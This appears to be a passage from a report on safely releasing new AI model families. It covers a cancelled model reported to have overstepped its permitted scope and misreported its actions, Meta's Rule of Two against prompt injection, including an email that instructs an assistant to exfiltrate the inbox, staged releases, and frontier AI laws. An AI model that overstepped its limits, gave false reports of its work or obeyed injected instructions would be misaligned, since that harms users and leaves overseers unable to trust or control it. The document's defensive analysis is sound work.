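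Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and one of whether it reported its actions truthfully. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised the Wall Street Journal's account that the model used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking, and hid what it had or had not done. Either failure makes the other harder to deal with, because a user who gets a false report can't tell that the agent went too far.

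The failures may have come with a useful ability. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An agent that keeps trying when blocked will finish more tasks, but it will also try harder to get around deliberate restrictions.

Twenty-seven days earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope. If that behaviour did not carry over to the next version in the same series, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a different architecture.

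The case shows that a developer can stop a release late and at some cost. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed a rule it had set in advance, because neither Gangwar nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the model's scores or the score it needed. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to a private company making it, since companies profit from having the best model on the market. He would rather governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

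Jackson is unconvinced by the suspicion that OpenAI wanted publicity for how powerful its model was, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety.

### Whether a delay hands the market to rivals

Some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson expected rivals to be tempted to exploit the gap. OpenAI had already paused some work on its models in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

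The cost of a delay depends on what a company can sell in the meantime. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, and it brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) noted. A start-up whose only product is a new kind of model would have nothing else to sell, so launching it with fewer abilities may be more realistic than not launching it at all.

Stopping would put each developer at less of a disadvantage if every developer had to stop for the same findings. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to work with other developers on voluntary standards, and to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Until such standards exist, the objection has some force, because a careful company doesn't make its customers safer by losing them to a careless one.

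### The Rule of Two

A developer can also limit what a new agent is able to do while nobody knows how well it resists attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes such a limit. Within one session, an agent working on its own should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A**: it processes text that may come from an attacker.
- **B**: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
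- **C**: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The rule restricts an agent only if it needs all three properties. That agent must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack needs A to get the instructions in, B to reach the private mail and C to send it out, so blocking any one of them stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (blocking A), work in a test account with no private data (blocking B), or send mail only to trusted people unless the user has checked the draft (blocking C). The first two would make a poor email assistant, so most developers would choose the third.

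Meta's other examples restrict different properties:

| Agent | What it may do | What Meta restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Search the web and use the traveller's private details | C | A person confirms each booking or payment; the agent opens only addresses supplied by trusted sources |
| Web researcher | Read any page and fill in forms | B | The browser is isolated and not logged in to anything |
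| Internal programming agent | Use and change some of a company's live systems | A | Filters admit only material from approved authors |

The rule suits a new model family because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. An agent with no private data cannot leak any, even if an attacker can easily mislead it. A developer can therefore release an agent with two of the three properties, study how it responds to attacks, and add the third later with an approval step.

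Meta admits that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, spam, excessive permissions or false statements in an answer, and that a user may approve a harmful request without reading it. It also admits that the rule doesn't suit some of the uses people most want, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or useless. Meta hopes that other AI systems can eventually give some of these approvals, but a developer would then have to test the supervising system against attack as well.

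An agent may also switch between combinations during a session. For example, it may browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This is safe only if the switch cannot be undone, because hostile text from the web may still be in the agent's context.

Meta counts a fresh context as a new session, but an agent with lasting memory may carry text from a web page into a session that appears to contain only trusted material. Developers should treat stored memories as untrusted unless they know where each one came from. Muse has memory and all three properties, so its safety depends heavily on Sentinel requesting approval at the right moments, but Sentinel failed to do so in NebuSec's attack.

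### Releasing in stages and keeping people free for repairs

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers to follow "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Even after the wider launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A few days is little time to learn from a first stage, so restricting those abilities probably improved safety more than staggering customer access did.

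Governments have also begun to ask for staged releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The EU code lists staged access among its possible safeguards and suggests starting with vetted users, then widening access as monitoring results come in.

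Testing in stages partly answers the objection that real use finds what tests miss. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that even a skilled small team cannot find everything that internet users will find after release, and that developers should set their thresholds with this in mind. Suppose that an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one session out of 10,000. Testers who run 2,000 ordinary sessions have an 18% chance of seeing it. If 500 volunteers then use the assistant four times a day for two weeks, the mistake has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in their 28,000 sessions.

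A staged release works for finding accidental failures, but an attacker may not be among the 500 volunteers, or may wait until the product has enough users to be worth attacking. The plan should therefore require active testing in each stage, such as a set number of hours from paid attackers, and fixing every serious problem they find.

A staged release does not work for a model that anyone can download. Sam Altman delayed an open model for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. The EU code suggests not making a model downloadable at first, so a developer could run it as a service for several months and then publish the weights. Waiting could slow safety research, because much of what researchers know about the safety of text diffusion comes from open models such as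 LLaDA. Publishing small versions early and large ones later would keep most of the research benefit.

Testing helps users only if somebody is free to act on the results. OpenAI planned to keep a response team on duty day and night to investigate new attacks on GPT-6 Astra. For a new family, some of the engineers who built the model should stay available after launch instead of moving straight to the next version, because few others will understand it.

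OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and planned to reduce the interruptions later. The monitor could pause a task in ChatGPT and ask the user to review an action, or stop the task altogether for customers who used the model through their own software. Starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence comes in is the opposite of taking on security debt, though users notice the inconvenience immediately and may never learn of the attacks the rules prevent.

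People who find flaws after launch need a way to report them, such as Meta's bug bounty for Muse. NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asks developers to keep collecting information about misuse after release and respond to it. The company should also notify the people it has affected. Jackson criticises OpenAI because its agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

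### An invented case: a text diffusion assistant with email access

Suppose the company behind the invented email assistant converts its autoregressive model into a text diffusion model to get faster replies. The login page, the mail connection and the button users press before the assistant writes to a new address stay the same.

The assistant reads strangers' mail and has access to a private mailbox, so under the Rule of Two the company has to restrict what it can do. The approval button covers messages to new addresses, but the assistant can also delete mail, which counts as changing something, so the company decides to require approval for deletions too.

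It then goes through its old test results:

| Old result | Does it still count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No message reaches a new address unless the user presses the button | Yes, after a quick repeat | Ordinary code outside the model enforces this |
| Security tests of the login page, storage and mail connection | Yes, where the code is unchanged | These tests did not depend on the model, though new flaws may have become public since |
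| A filter blocks known attacks in incoming mail | Partly | It still recognises the same wording, but other wording may mislead the new model |
| The model refuses harmful requests | No | The conversion or the new writing order may have weakened its safety training |
| The model resists prompt injection | No | The attacks in the test were written for a model that works from left to right |
| A filter cuts off an answer at its first harmful sentence | No | The model may fill in the harmful part before the beginning |
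| The model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | No | New training may have made it too cautious |

The company repeats all the tests in the last four rows. Testers also vary the length of the answers and compare those the model writes from left to right with those it generates by diffusion, as they could with DiffusionGemma. Outside testers get the design documents and two months to develop attacks for this kind of model. A final group attacks the complete product, including its filters and the approval screen.

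Before the first results arrive, the company writes down what would delay the release:

- A message reaches a new address without approval, even once.
- The new model gives harmful answers clearly more often than the old one, when testers have written attacks for each.
- A serious flaw in the mail connection is still open.
- Testers are still finding new kinds of attack at the same rate when their time runs out.

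The first condition allows no exceptions because the button is ordinary code and should work every time. The last is needed because testers who are still finding new attacks at a steady rate are far from having found them all.

Suppose that hidden text gets the assistant to try to forward private mail in 40 of 200 tests, and the button stops it every time. None of the four conditions applies, but the result rules out a planned version that would send mail without asking. The company also has to rely on users to check each request before approving it. If users approve 2% of such requests out of habit, the attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4% of the time. An attacker who sent one email to each of 100,000 users would get private mail from about 400 of them.

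The company had not thought of this, so it adds a fifth condition that limits the combined rate. It also tests a clearer approval screen on volunteers. Adding a condition late is acceptable if it makes the plan stricter. Meanwhile the old assistant stays in service, and the main drawback of the delay is slower replies.

### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI apply to a model mostly because of how much computing went into it and how much money its developer makes. None applies because a model's architecture is new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's law and the EU code, among others. It notes that it depends on legal computing thresholds, unlike the company's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

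California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers. Developers must publish information about a model when they release it or substantially modify it. Converting a very large model to text diffusion could count as a substantial modification, but the law does not specify which tests the developer should run.

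New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news service The Paypers, large developers above the same revenue level will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor might ask why a company relied on old safety results for a new architecture, but an annual audit could come months after the model's release.

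The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also add a smaller model to this group. The criteria include two of the ways a model family can be new, the kinds of input and output it handles and the tools it can use, but not how it generates text.

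These thresholds are far above the diffusion models that researchers have studied most. A common estimate of training work is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 2.3 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 1.1 × 10²³ training operations. That is about a ninetieth of the EU's threshold and a nine-hundredth of California's.

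The laws are also written for much larger harms than stolen email. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unless the invented company were very large, none of these laws would require it to repeat its safety tests before switching to text diffusion. If the company had customers in the EU and someone stole their mail, data protection law would normally require it to tell the authorities within 72 hours of finding out.
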